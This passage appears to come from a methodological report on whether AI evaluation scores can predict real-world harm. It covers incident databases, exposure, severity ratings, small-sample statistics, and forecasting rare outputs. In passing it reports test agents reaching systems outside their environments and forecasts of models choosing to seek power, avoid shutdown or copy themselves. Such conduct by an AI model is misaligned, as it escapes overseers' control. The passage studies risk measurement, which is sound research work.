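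Journalists' interests change over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted media reports into 14 themes and found that some received a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others only intermittent attention. Recorded incidents of one kind may therefore rise because harm has increased or because journalists have become more interested in that kind of incident.

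### Entries that contain one case or thousands

The number of entries can differ from the number of harms because one entry may cover several cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which AI chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. They used a language model to find matching entries and estimate how many cases each one contained, then checked the results by hand.

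| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: estimated cases in them | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: separate individual cases in them | 1 | 3 |

In the AI Incident Database, the number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold. Two entries account for almost all of the increase in cases. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas across several platforms. Six of the other entries from 2025 describe individual people.

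Three more entries describe safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. If an analyst included such entries in y, the index would partly predict test results from other test results, and it could look accurate without predicting any real harm.

The OECD monitor, by contrast, overcounts incidents. Its 77 entries for 2025 contained only three separate individual cases, because many were duplicates or general articles about the danger. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event, and later articles are likely to become new entries. A lawsuit filed months after a death could therefore appear as a second incident. The AI Incident Database can also count a harm twice, because its rules allow an entry for a whole campaign, such as a series of scams, as well as entries for individual cases within it.

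### Missing exposure data

Even a perfect count of incidents would not show which model is more dangerous to use. Let E be a model's exposure, measured in conversations for example, h the number of incidents per conversation, and r the share of incidents that reach the database. The expected number of recorded incidents is then

recorded incidents = E × h × r.

The databases contain only the left-hand side. The following example compares a popular model with a rarely used one:

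| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 million | 20 million |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 5 |
| Recorded incidents per million conversations | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Share of incidents recorded | 50% | 10% |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 50 |
| Actual incidents per million conversations | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Model A has ten times as many recorded incidents as Model B but only a fifth as many per conversation, because it has 50 times as many conversations. If journalists also pay more attention to the popular model, making its incidents five times as likely to be recorded, as assumed here, then Model B's true rate per conversation is 25 times Model A's. An index fitted to the raw counts would therefore track how widely each model is used.

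Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate exposure for their self-harm example. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also reported how often its models respond to such conversations as intended. The researchers assumed both figures apply to all chatbots and combined them with estimates of the number of American users.

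| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, the number of undesired responses rose by two thirds, while their share of conversations fell by almost half. The evidence is weak, however. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates gives a probability of only 59% that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. Most undesired responses may also lead to no injury.

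Counting recorded incidents works best for comparing one period with another, because a constant reporting bias cancels out. If a database misses 90% of cases in both years, the trend is still correct. An index of danger also has to compare different models, and the bias cancels out in that comparison only if reporters cover every model equally well.

Even the trend in deliberate attacks may be impossible to estimate, because attackers don't announce that they used AI and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

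They make the choice of denominator explicit by phrasing every question as "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" For an index of cyber risk, the question might be "Among tasks in which a given model works as an agent with internet access, how many lead to unauthorised access to another system per quarter?" Answering it would require the number of such tasks, which only the developer and its large customers are likely to know.

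### How severity is distributed

The MIT tracker has the most detailed public data on severity. Each incident has a rating for each of ten types of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), though the data also contain some zeros. Direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the report have separate ratings.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the 1,498 incidents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* in June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5. Severe cases are therefore rare even among reported incidents. But the tracker rates every incident for every type of harm, so many of the low ratings belong to incidents that were never about money. Environmental ratings are even more uneven, as only one incident in the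 tracker is rated above 1 for direct environmental damage.

Two summary measures condense such ratings into one number per type of harm. The first, called AIH, comes from Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*. It sorts the incidents from least to most severe, plots the level of severity against the cumulative share of incidents, and takes the area under the curve. On the tracker's six levels (0 to 5), a rating of s adds a strip whose width is the share of incidents with that rating and whose average height is (s + 0.5)/6. The total area is therefore

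AIH = (average rating + 0.5)/6.

An average rating treats the steps between levels as equal, which the method is supposed to avoid. It is also a poor measure of how common the most severe incidents are. AIH is 0.42 if every incident has a rating of 2, and also if three quarters have a rating of 1 and one quarter are catastrophes with a rating of 5.

The second measure, a version of the Gini index of inequality, shows how unevenly incidents are spread over the five positive levels, with direct, indirect and inferred harm combined. The table gives both measures for four of the ten types of harm. The average rating is calculated from AIH.

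| Type of harm | AIH (direct harm) | Average direct rating | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

Environmental harm has the highest Gini index of all ten types but the lowest average direct rating. Its index is high because the index measures how unevenly ratings are spread across levels, and almost all its ratings are at level 1. The index would be just as high if those ratings were at level 5, because the formula does not use the order of the levels. Giudici and colleagues suggest that types with a high index may deserve closer examination, but acknowledge that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity.

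In the original AIH study, Vei and colleagues applied the measure to 816 expert annotations of incidents from another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, and found that political and physical harms were the most concentrated. But their severity levels rank the groups affected, such as users, workers and investors, instead of the size of the harm, so a minor injury and a death count equally if both victims belong to the same group.

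None of these measures can be used to estimate how heavy the extreme tail is. A scale that stops at 5 gives the same rating to a catastrophe and to one a hundred times worse, whereas the extreme value methods used for financial losses require actual amounts. The ratings also cover only reported harms. Since dramatic events are more likely to make the news, severe cases may make up a larger share of a database than of all harms.

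The ratings are not very reliable either. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated 10 incidents on all ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models met the low standard of agreeing with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other.

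Even occasional rating errors can distort the count of catastrophic incidents, because mild ratings are much more common than severe ones. If 1% of the 1,166 incidents with a financial rating of 1 were wrongly rated 5, they would add about 12 incidents to the 10 already at that level.

### Agents that reached outside systems during tests

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were testing reached computer systems outside their test environments. These cases are closer to loss of control than a typical deepfake scam is, and the developer is known in each case. They also fit the OECD's terminology, which covers harm from developing an AI system as well as from using it.

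Records of AI incidents are difficult to use as data. Several incidents arose from misconfigured tests, and some involved the same outside tester. If one faulty set-up gives several models access to the internet, the resulting incidents are not independent, and are evidence about the set-up as much as about the models. An analyst should record which tester and which fault each case involved, to avoid counting one mistake as separate evidence against several models.

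For incidents that happen before release, the right denominator for exposure is the number of test runs in which the agent could have reached an outside system, not the number of public users. A developer that runs more tests, monitors them more closely and publishes what it finds will have more recorded incidents than a less careful competitor with an equally dangerous model.

Some AI incidents become public only months after they happen, so counts for recent periods are incomplete and make the newest models look safer than they are. Leaving out recent data, such as the latest two quarters, can reduce this bias, but the index then takes longer to reflect new kinds of harm.

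### Reporting duties

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but the existing laws cover few systems. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed them as of May 2026:

- **European Union.** The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems will have to report to national authorities once the Act's postponed rules for those systems take effect.
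- **California.** The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. It covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.
- **New York.** The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act has a similarly narrow scope and takes effect in 2027.

Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required or even encouraged reports of AI incidents specifically. They also criticised the EU's definition of a serious incident for excluding many harms that most people would consider serious.

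The EU has no mandate to combine the reports or publish them, and the two state laws do not require public disclosure. Because the duties for advanced models fall on their developers, the reports should at least identify the model involved. The EU also requires providers of these models to collect and analyse data on them after release, but doesn't prescribe a method. This data could include how much people use each model. A regulator that received both the incident reports and usage data could calculate incident rates for individual models, but outside researchers would still have to rely mainly on the news.

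## What can be learned from few incidents

Severe incidents are so rare that even a perfect database would contain few of them. If an analyst has a year of complete records for 40 models and wants to predict the 0.95 quantile of harm, only two of the 40 outcomes will lie beyond it on average. Giglio and colleagues used American data spanning roughly 790 months, about 40 of which fell below the 5th percentile, the equivalent quantile in their data. They still settled for predicting the less extreme 20th percentile.

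### Too few outcomes in the tail

A rule of thumb from *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) shows how far 40 models fall short. For an upper quantile τ, the analyst takes the number of observations expected beyond the quantile and divides it by the number of predictors:

(1 − τ)n/d,

where n is the number of observations and d is the number of predictors, here counting the intercept as one. The usual bell-curve confidence intervals work well once this ratio reaches about 15 to 20, provided the predictors vary continuously. With one index and an intercept, 40 models give a ratio of 1. The analyst would need 600 to 800 models. The finance data reach 79 at the 20th percentile but only 20 at the 5th, and even that is generous because the three-month outcomes overlap.

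Yes-or-no predictors need even more data. In a study of birthweights, one such predictor applied to 2% of the sample. Among 10,000 births, 500 fall in the lowest 5%, but only about 10 of those would be in that 2%. If four of the 40 AI models are openly downloadable, the expected number of those four beyond the 0.95 quantile is 0.2.

The rule may be too strict. *Nonparametric smoothing for extremal quantile regression with heavy tailed distributions* (2019) describes it as conservative and mentions another rule that sets the threshold at about three tail observations in samples of up to roughly 1,000. A sample of forty models falls short of that threshold too.

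*Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016) reviews confidence intervals for tails with few observations, which allow for lopsided errors. These intervals describe the uncertainty more accurately but cannot reduce it. They also assume that extreme events do not cluster, for example that one market crash rarely follows right after another. AI incidents may well cluster, because one new attack technique can work on several models in the same week.

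### No incidents, or a handful

Even without a regression, it is possible to put an upper limit on the rate of severe incidents. If a severe incident has probability p in each of n independent model-years, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Forty model-years without a severe incident are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any annual rate up to about 7%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 model-years without a severe incident, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

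A record with no incidents doesn't help us judge whether an index predicts severe harm. If 20 models have high index values, 20 have low ones and neither group has an incident, the annual incident rate in each group could be anything from zero to 14%.

Now suppose a few of the 40 models have a severe incident, and all of those models are in the high-index half. A useless index could achieve this by luck, with the following probability:

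| Models with a severe incident | Probability that all are in the high half by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 0.16% |

Reaching the 5% significance level takes at least five incidents with no exceptions, and real indices will have exceptions. Suppose the probability of a severe incident is 5% per quarter for high-index models and 1% for the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, an analyst needs about 560 model-quarters, split evenly between the two groups, with around 17 severe incidents among them. If the probabilities are 2% and 1%, the analyst needs about 4,600 model-quarters and 70 incidents.

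### Fitting and searching by chance

These figures apply to an index whose formula the analyst chose before looking at the harm data. Fitting the weights to the harm makes chance successes much easier. With as many independent scores as models, a linear index can fit any record of harm exactly. Take two models and two scores:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 |

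If Model A caused $9 million of harm and Model B caused none, an index with weights of −3 and 6 fits the harm figures perfectly. If Model B caused the $9 million instead, weights of 6 and −3 fit perfectly. Some set of weights would have fitted any outcome, so the perfect fit is not evidence for either index.

Overfitting starts well before there are as many scores as models. In an ordinary regression with an intercept, p scores unrelated to the outcome explain on average p/(n − 1) of the variation in that outcome among n models. With 19 scores and 40 models, that is 49%.

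Testing the evaluations one at a time doesn't avoid the problem. If 30 evaluations are useless and independent, and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one apparent success is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

If the evaluations are correlated, the probability is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.17% for each of the 30 tests. In the example with 40 models, a significant result would then require eight incidents, all in the evaluation's high half, instead of five.

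The correction has to count every version of the analysis that was tried, including different harms, thresholds, time lags and scoring rules. Wang and colleagues show that the scoring rule alone can change a correlation from positive to negative. They compared models' results on R-Judge, the test of recognising unsafe actions, with how reliably the same models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 18 models, after adjustment for general knowledge, the correlation was +0.41 using specificity, +0.19 using balanced accuracy and −0.46 using recall.

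Relationships found by searching a small sample also look stronger than they are. In the same audit, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and a general-knowledge test was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. In their comparison with success at ordinary tasks, Wang and colleagues estimated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation only if it was at least about 0.62. In a sample that small, a weak correlation reaches significance only if chance has inflated the estimate. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* describes a similar problem in medicine, where selecting predictors in small studies leads to unreliable coefficients and inaccurate predictions.

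### How many incidents per predictor

Medical researchers often require at least ten events per predictor when they model a yes-or-no outcome. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for assessing such research, counts every predictor the researchers examined, not just those in the final formula. Testing thirty evaluations as predictors would therefore require at least 300 severe incidents. If 3% of models have a severe incident each quarter, 40 models would take more than 60 years to produce that many.

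An index with weights chosen in advance counts as a single predictor, so ten incidents would satisfy the rule. The first principal component qualifies, but an index from partial quantile regression does not. When incidents are scarce, this is a strong reason to start with an unsupervised index, even if better weights exist.

Counting AI models instead of incidents would overstate how many predictors the data can support. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, a study of surgical patients, made the same mistake by planning for ten patients per predictor instead of ten events. It ended up with 115 patients but only 18 events for six predictors, and it presents the resulting model as exploratory.

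The rule of ten events per variable has little support. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, point out that three well-known simulation studies had conflicting results. One found no major problems above ten events per variable, another found serious problems mainly between two and four, and the third found substantial problems even above ten. In their own simulations, the error also depended on the total sample size and the strength of the relationship.

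They traced part of the disagreement to separation, which occurs when the predictors perfectly divide the events from the non-events. If the only two severe incidents involve the two models with the highest index values, the best-fitting logistic curve is infinitely steep, and the software reports an arbitrary large number. Firth's correction keeps the estimate finite by penalizing extreme coefficients. It also reduced ordinary small-sample error, cutting the average overestimate of coefficients from 8.4% to 0.4% when there were six to ten events per predictor.

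Newer guidance bases the required sample size on how accurate the forecasts are expected to be. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* applies a formula by Riley and others to 19 predictors and an outcome that affects 18.5% of people. The required sample is 488 people with 91 events, or fewer than five events per predictor. But this result assumes that the predictors are strongly related to the outcome, and nobody knows whether AI evaluation scores are strongly related to severe harm.

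Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the formula by simulation in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*. They looked for the smallest sample that kept the forecasts from being much too extreme on new cases. The table shows their results for ten predictors and an event that occurs in 5% of cases. A higher AUC means the predictors better separate cases with an event from those without one.

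| AUC | Cases needed | Events among them | Events per predictor | Cases according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3,124 | 156 | 16 | 3,494 |
| 0.80 | 1,574 | 79 | 8 | 1,395 |
| 0.90 | 1,095 | 55 | 5 | 652 |

No fixed number of events per predictor fits all three rows. Weak predictors need the most data, and the formula underestimates the amount needed when the predictors are very good. The simulated cases were also independent of one another, but AI models are not independent.

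King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, also showed that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events, even with thousands of observations, which is the more dangerous error for a warning system. They provide corrections for this. In their data on pairs of countries, the pair was at war in only 1,042 of 303,814 observations, and most of the others added almost no information. Researchers can therefore save effort by keeping every event, taking a small random sample of the rest and correcting the estimated probabilities afterwards.

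An AI analyst could do the same with model-quarters, and use the effort saved to get better scores and usage figures for the ones selected. The two groups must come from the same population. If the incidents came from news stories about famous models and the cases without incidents came from a list of obscure ones, fame would look like a cause of harm. The method also doesn't solve the main problem, the shortage of incidents, because it only reduces the number of cases without incidents that the analyst has to study.

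### Models from the same developer

A developer's models often share training data, methods and safeguards, so a second model from the same company adds less information than a model from a new one. Suppose that each of J developers has m models, and that the outcomes of two models from one developer have a correlation of ρ. For estimating average harm, the n = Jm models are worth

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

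independent ones.

Wang and colleagues provide a rough idea of ρ. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in models' ranks on the blackmail-and-leaking test, and 57% on a jailbreak test. If harm clustered as strongly, 40 models from eight developers would be worth about 17 independent ones using the first figure, or 12 using the second. Adding more models from those eight developers could not raise the total above about 24 or 14, because the formula approaches J/ρ. The loss is smaller for estimating the slope of an index if the index varies a lot among each developer's own models.

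The natural check is to leave out one developer at a time, fit the index to the others and forecast harm for the one left out. This shows whether the index works for a developer it wasn't fitted to, but eight developers provide only eight tests. If a useless index had an even chance of beating a rival forecast in each test, it would have a 14% chance of winning at least six of the eight and a 3.5% chance of winning at least seven. Leaving out a developer also removes its incidents from the fit. If one developer's models account for five of eight severe incidents, leaving it out means fitting the weights to the other three.

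### Everything rises together

Evaluation scores, AI use and recorded incidents have all grown. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites 233 new entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before, and a higher count for 2025 before that year ended. If incidents grew by 56% a year for five years, the annual count would have a correlation of 0.97 with the calendar year. Any index that rose steadily over those years would correlate with incidents about as strongly.

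Index scores and incident counts can both rise over time without being related, so the analyst has to adjust for time directly, for example by adding each model's release date to the regression. Holding out the latest year does not reveal the coincidence, because both usually keep rising. Holding out developers does not reveal it either, because all developers' models improved over the same years.

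The more closely the index follows the release date, the more observations the analyst needs to tell whether it has any predictive value of its own. If the date explains a share R² of the variation in the index, the analyst can use only the remaining 1 − R² for this test, and needs about 1/(1 − R²) times as many observations to get the same precision as with an index unrelated to the date. An index that followed the date as closely as the capability benchmarks in Krakauer's data do would require about two to four times as many observations.

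Comparing models only with others in the same calendar quarter is stricter, but it discards all data from quarters in which no model has a severe incident.

Adjusting for use requires no additional incidents if the analyst assumes that harm is proportional to use and divides harm by use. Without that assumption, use becomes another predictor, and estimating its effect requires more data. In both cases, the analyst needs usage figures for every model, including those without incidents.

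### When a high score prevents the harm

A good index can look useless because people act on it, as with interest-rate cuts in finance. Suppose that, without restrictions, models with high index values would cause a severe incident in 5% of quarters, compared with 1% for the others. If developers restrict the high-index models and this prevents 80% of their incidents, both groups have a rate of 1%, and the index appears to have no predictive value. If the restrictions prevent 90%, the high-index models have a rate of 0.5% and look safer than the rest.

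In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

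If few cyberattacks with Astra come to light, there are at least three possible reasons. The restrictions may have worked, the model may have been less dangerous than the assessment implied, or attackers may have used it without anyone finding out. The number of known incidents alone is not enough to tell these reasons apart.

Adding a variable for restrictions to the regression helps only if some models with similar scores were restricted and others were not. If every model above a threshold is restricted and none below it is, the analyst cannot separate the effect of the restrictions from that of a high score. Comparing models just above the threshold with those just below it would estimate the restrictions' effect, but this requires many models close to the threshold. OpenAI has only one model in its first release at the Critical level.

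Comparing users with full access to users of the public version would provide more observations from a single model. But developers give full access to people they trust, so a low rate of misuse among them would not show how the public would behave.

### Training towards the index

Developers can also change the index value without changing how dangerous the model is. Once customers or regulators rely on an index, a developer has a reason to train on questions similar to those in the evaluations, adjust the model's refusals to fit the graders' habits, or choose the version that scores best.

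Choosing which version of a model to release by its index value weakens the index, even if no one cheats. Suppose the index is the sum of a version's true danger and random error, which vary independently between versions, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer builds ten versions and releases the one with the lowest index value, its index will on average be 2.2 units lower than a typical version's. Its true danger will on average be only 1.1 units lower, because the other half of the difference is random error.

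Deliberately training for the tests can do more damage, because a developer can keep raising the scores after the danger has stopped falling. If the index's weights are published, developers can also see which tests are most worth training for. An index that once predicted harm could then stop predicting it, and the incident record would look the same as if people had acted on correct warnings by imposing restrictions. But when training is the cause, a low-risk value is false reassurance.

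If a model does well on the published questions but poorly on new ones of the same kind and difficulty, its index value is probably inflated. Testers can also keep some questions secret. But the relationship between the index and harm may change once developers know about the index, so an analyst has to check it again on models released afterwards. Older incidents then become weaker evidence, which leaves even less data to learn from.

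### The least a credible test would need

A test of whether an index predicts severe harm would have to meet at least four conditions:

1. The analyst fixes the outcome in advance. This means publishing the type of harm, the severity threshold, the period and the formula for the index before counting any incidents.
2. The data include exposure for every model, with or without incidents, along with its access to tools and its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that understanding a system's risk requires examining how people actually use it and what happens as a result.
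3. The test covers models that played no part in setting the weights, including some from developers whose models played no part either.
4. The index beats a simple rival, such as a forecast from release date and use alone. If it doesn't, the evaluations have added nothing to what the calendar and the usage figures already provide.

Meeting these conditions requires more incidents. The earlier calculation, for a fivefold difference in risk, put the requirement at about 17 severe incidents among independent model-quarters. If similarity between models doubles that number and adjusting for release date doubles it again, the requirement is nearly 70. The medical checklist mentions a suggested minimum of 100 events and 100 non-events for checking a finished prediction model.

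By comparison, in June 2026 the MIT tracker had 10 incidents with its highest rating for direct financial harm, across all AI systems and all years. An analyst could reach 70 incidents much sooner by lowering the severity threshold, but the test would then show whether the index predicts moderate harm rather than severe harm.

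## Stand-ins for missing incident data

Besides lowering the severity threshold, an analyst with too few severe incidents can extrapolate from rare outputs in tests, use simulations or near misses as the outcome to predict, ask experts, or estimate fewer weights. Each of these methods relies on an assumption in place of the missing incidents.

### Forecasting rare outputs

If a chatbot explains how to make a poison gas in one conversation out of a million, a test of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly miss it. Over a billion conversations, it will happen about 1,000 times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use, because people use these models so much.

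Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such failures from much smaller tests. Their method has five steps:

1. **Collect queries.** Take a sample of the queries that users will send.
2. **Estimate elicitation probabilities.** A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Responses vary at random, so a model that refuses a request 999 times may comply the next time.
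3. **Transform them.** Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. **Fit a line to the tail.** Using the ten highest scores, fit ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. **Extend the line.** The highest score among n queries is roughly the one that a share 1/n of queries exceed. Set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability.

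The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and for one of them, the Gumbel, this line is approximately straight, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. In the example below, the factor is 0.8. The first two rows come from a test and the rest are forecasts.

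| Number of queries | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The chance of at least one bad output also depends on the less risky queries. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, that chance is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast misuse from 900 queries to 90,000.

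The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, which is larger than these figures suggest. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

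Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test with complete responses, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points on questions where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one. Forecasts are most useful for those questions. An AI model wrote the questions, which were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently in real tasks.

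The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment. The experiments met this assumption because the same AI model generated both sets. In real use, one query in 10,000 might come from an attacker with a new jailbreak that works half the time. A million queries would then include 100 such attacks, and a forecast based on ordinary queries would miss the 50 or so that succeed.

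Two follow-ups from 2026 also divide queries or tasks at random, so they don't test this assumption either. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risks among the remaining 70%, and reports a reliable approximation. But the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. If the split was by paraphrase, as the description suggests, almost every request appeared in both sets. The second set was also only 2.3 times as large as the first. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to AI agents and trains them so that a small set of tasks better predicts their worst failures in a larger set.

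Another follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), estimates the probabilities of individual rare events more precisely and suggests using these estimates in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. Better estimates would reduce random error but wouldn't help with queries that the test doesn't represent.

An analyst could fit the index using the forecast probability of a harmful output as the outcome. Every model would then have a value, and the values would vary continuously, which would remove the mostly zero outcomes that make quantile regression fail. But the analyst would be predicting one test result from others. To predict harm, they would still need to know how often a harmful output leads to actual harm.

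### Simulations and near misses

Simulations let researchers study situations that would be too dangerous in real life, as Huang and colleagues did with loss of control. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how often certain behaviours occur with realistic prompts, but the estimates become too coarse when the behaviour is very rare. If a model completes 10,000 simulated tasks without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if users gave it 10 million tasks a day.

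In practice, then, a simulation often measures milder and more frequent failures. This is enough for an index if the models rank in the same order on these failures as on severe harm. The following imaginary case shows how the ranking can reverse:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 simulated tasks | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Minor incidents per million real tasks | 400 | 200 | 100 |
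| Share of incidents that become severe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Severe incidents per billion real tasks | 40 | 100 | 400 |

The simulation predicts minor incidents perfectly, since Model A has four times as many as Model C in both settings. But Model C causes ten times as many severe incidents as Model A, so the share of its minor incidents that become severe is 40 times as high. Model C might be more capable and rarely make mistakes, but have access to more important systems.

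Near misses have the advantage of coming from real use. If there are ten near misses for every severe incident, a model with 5 severe incidents will have about 50 near misses. Random variation is then about 14% of the count (√50/50) instead of 45% (√5/5), so near misses measure the model's risk about three times as precisely.

Near misses can stand in for incidents only if the ratio of near misses to incidents is the same for every model. Suppose two models each get into 100 dangerous situations, but one developer's staff intervene in time in 95 of them and the other's in only 50. The first model has 95 near misses and 5 incidents, and the second has 50 of each. The first model looks almost twice as dangerous when judged by near misses, although it has a tenth as many incidents.

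An analyst can test a stand-in by comparing how models rank on incidents of different severity. If the ranking is similar for minor and moderate incidents, and again for moderate and serious ones, it is more likely to hold for severe harm. If the agreement weakens at each level, the stand-in is probably unsuitable.

### Expert estimates

Experts can estimate the probability of harm before it happens. They usually divide a harmful scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. SaferAI, a research organisation, has used this method to connect benchmark results to cyberattacks.

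The pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) described a criminal group that attacks a large company by tricking its staff with targeted emails. Experts estimated the probability of one step in the attack, in which the group develops and installs malware. Without AI, this probability was 25%, a figure from earlier work with professional forecasters.

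The researchers then asked how the probability would change if the group had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, each listed with the time the fastest human team needed to solve it. Two groups of experts discussed the tasks separately. The table shows the average final estimates of the five experts with an estimate for every task, three in Group A and two in Group B.

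| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest task, individual estimates ranged from 38% to 75%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that isolated challenges reveal little about malware development, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use AI effectively. Because the estimates for each step are multiplied together, this disagreement changes the scenario's estimated harm by a factor of almost two.

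The five estimates are also not independent, because the experts saw their colleagues' answers before giving their final ones. One member of Group A, for example, moved from 40% to 55% on the fourth task. The agreement within each group may therefore partly reflect the discussion. The experts had only 15 minutes per task, and some felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had raised their estimates.

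A larger study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine complete scenarios. In one, skilled criminals break into small and medium-sized firms, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The next table contains the estimates for attacks without AI. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles, and each probability is conditional on the previous steps having succeeded.

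| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Exploring the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
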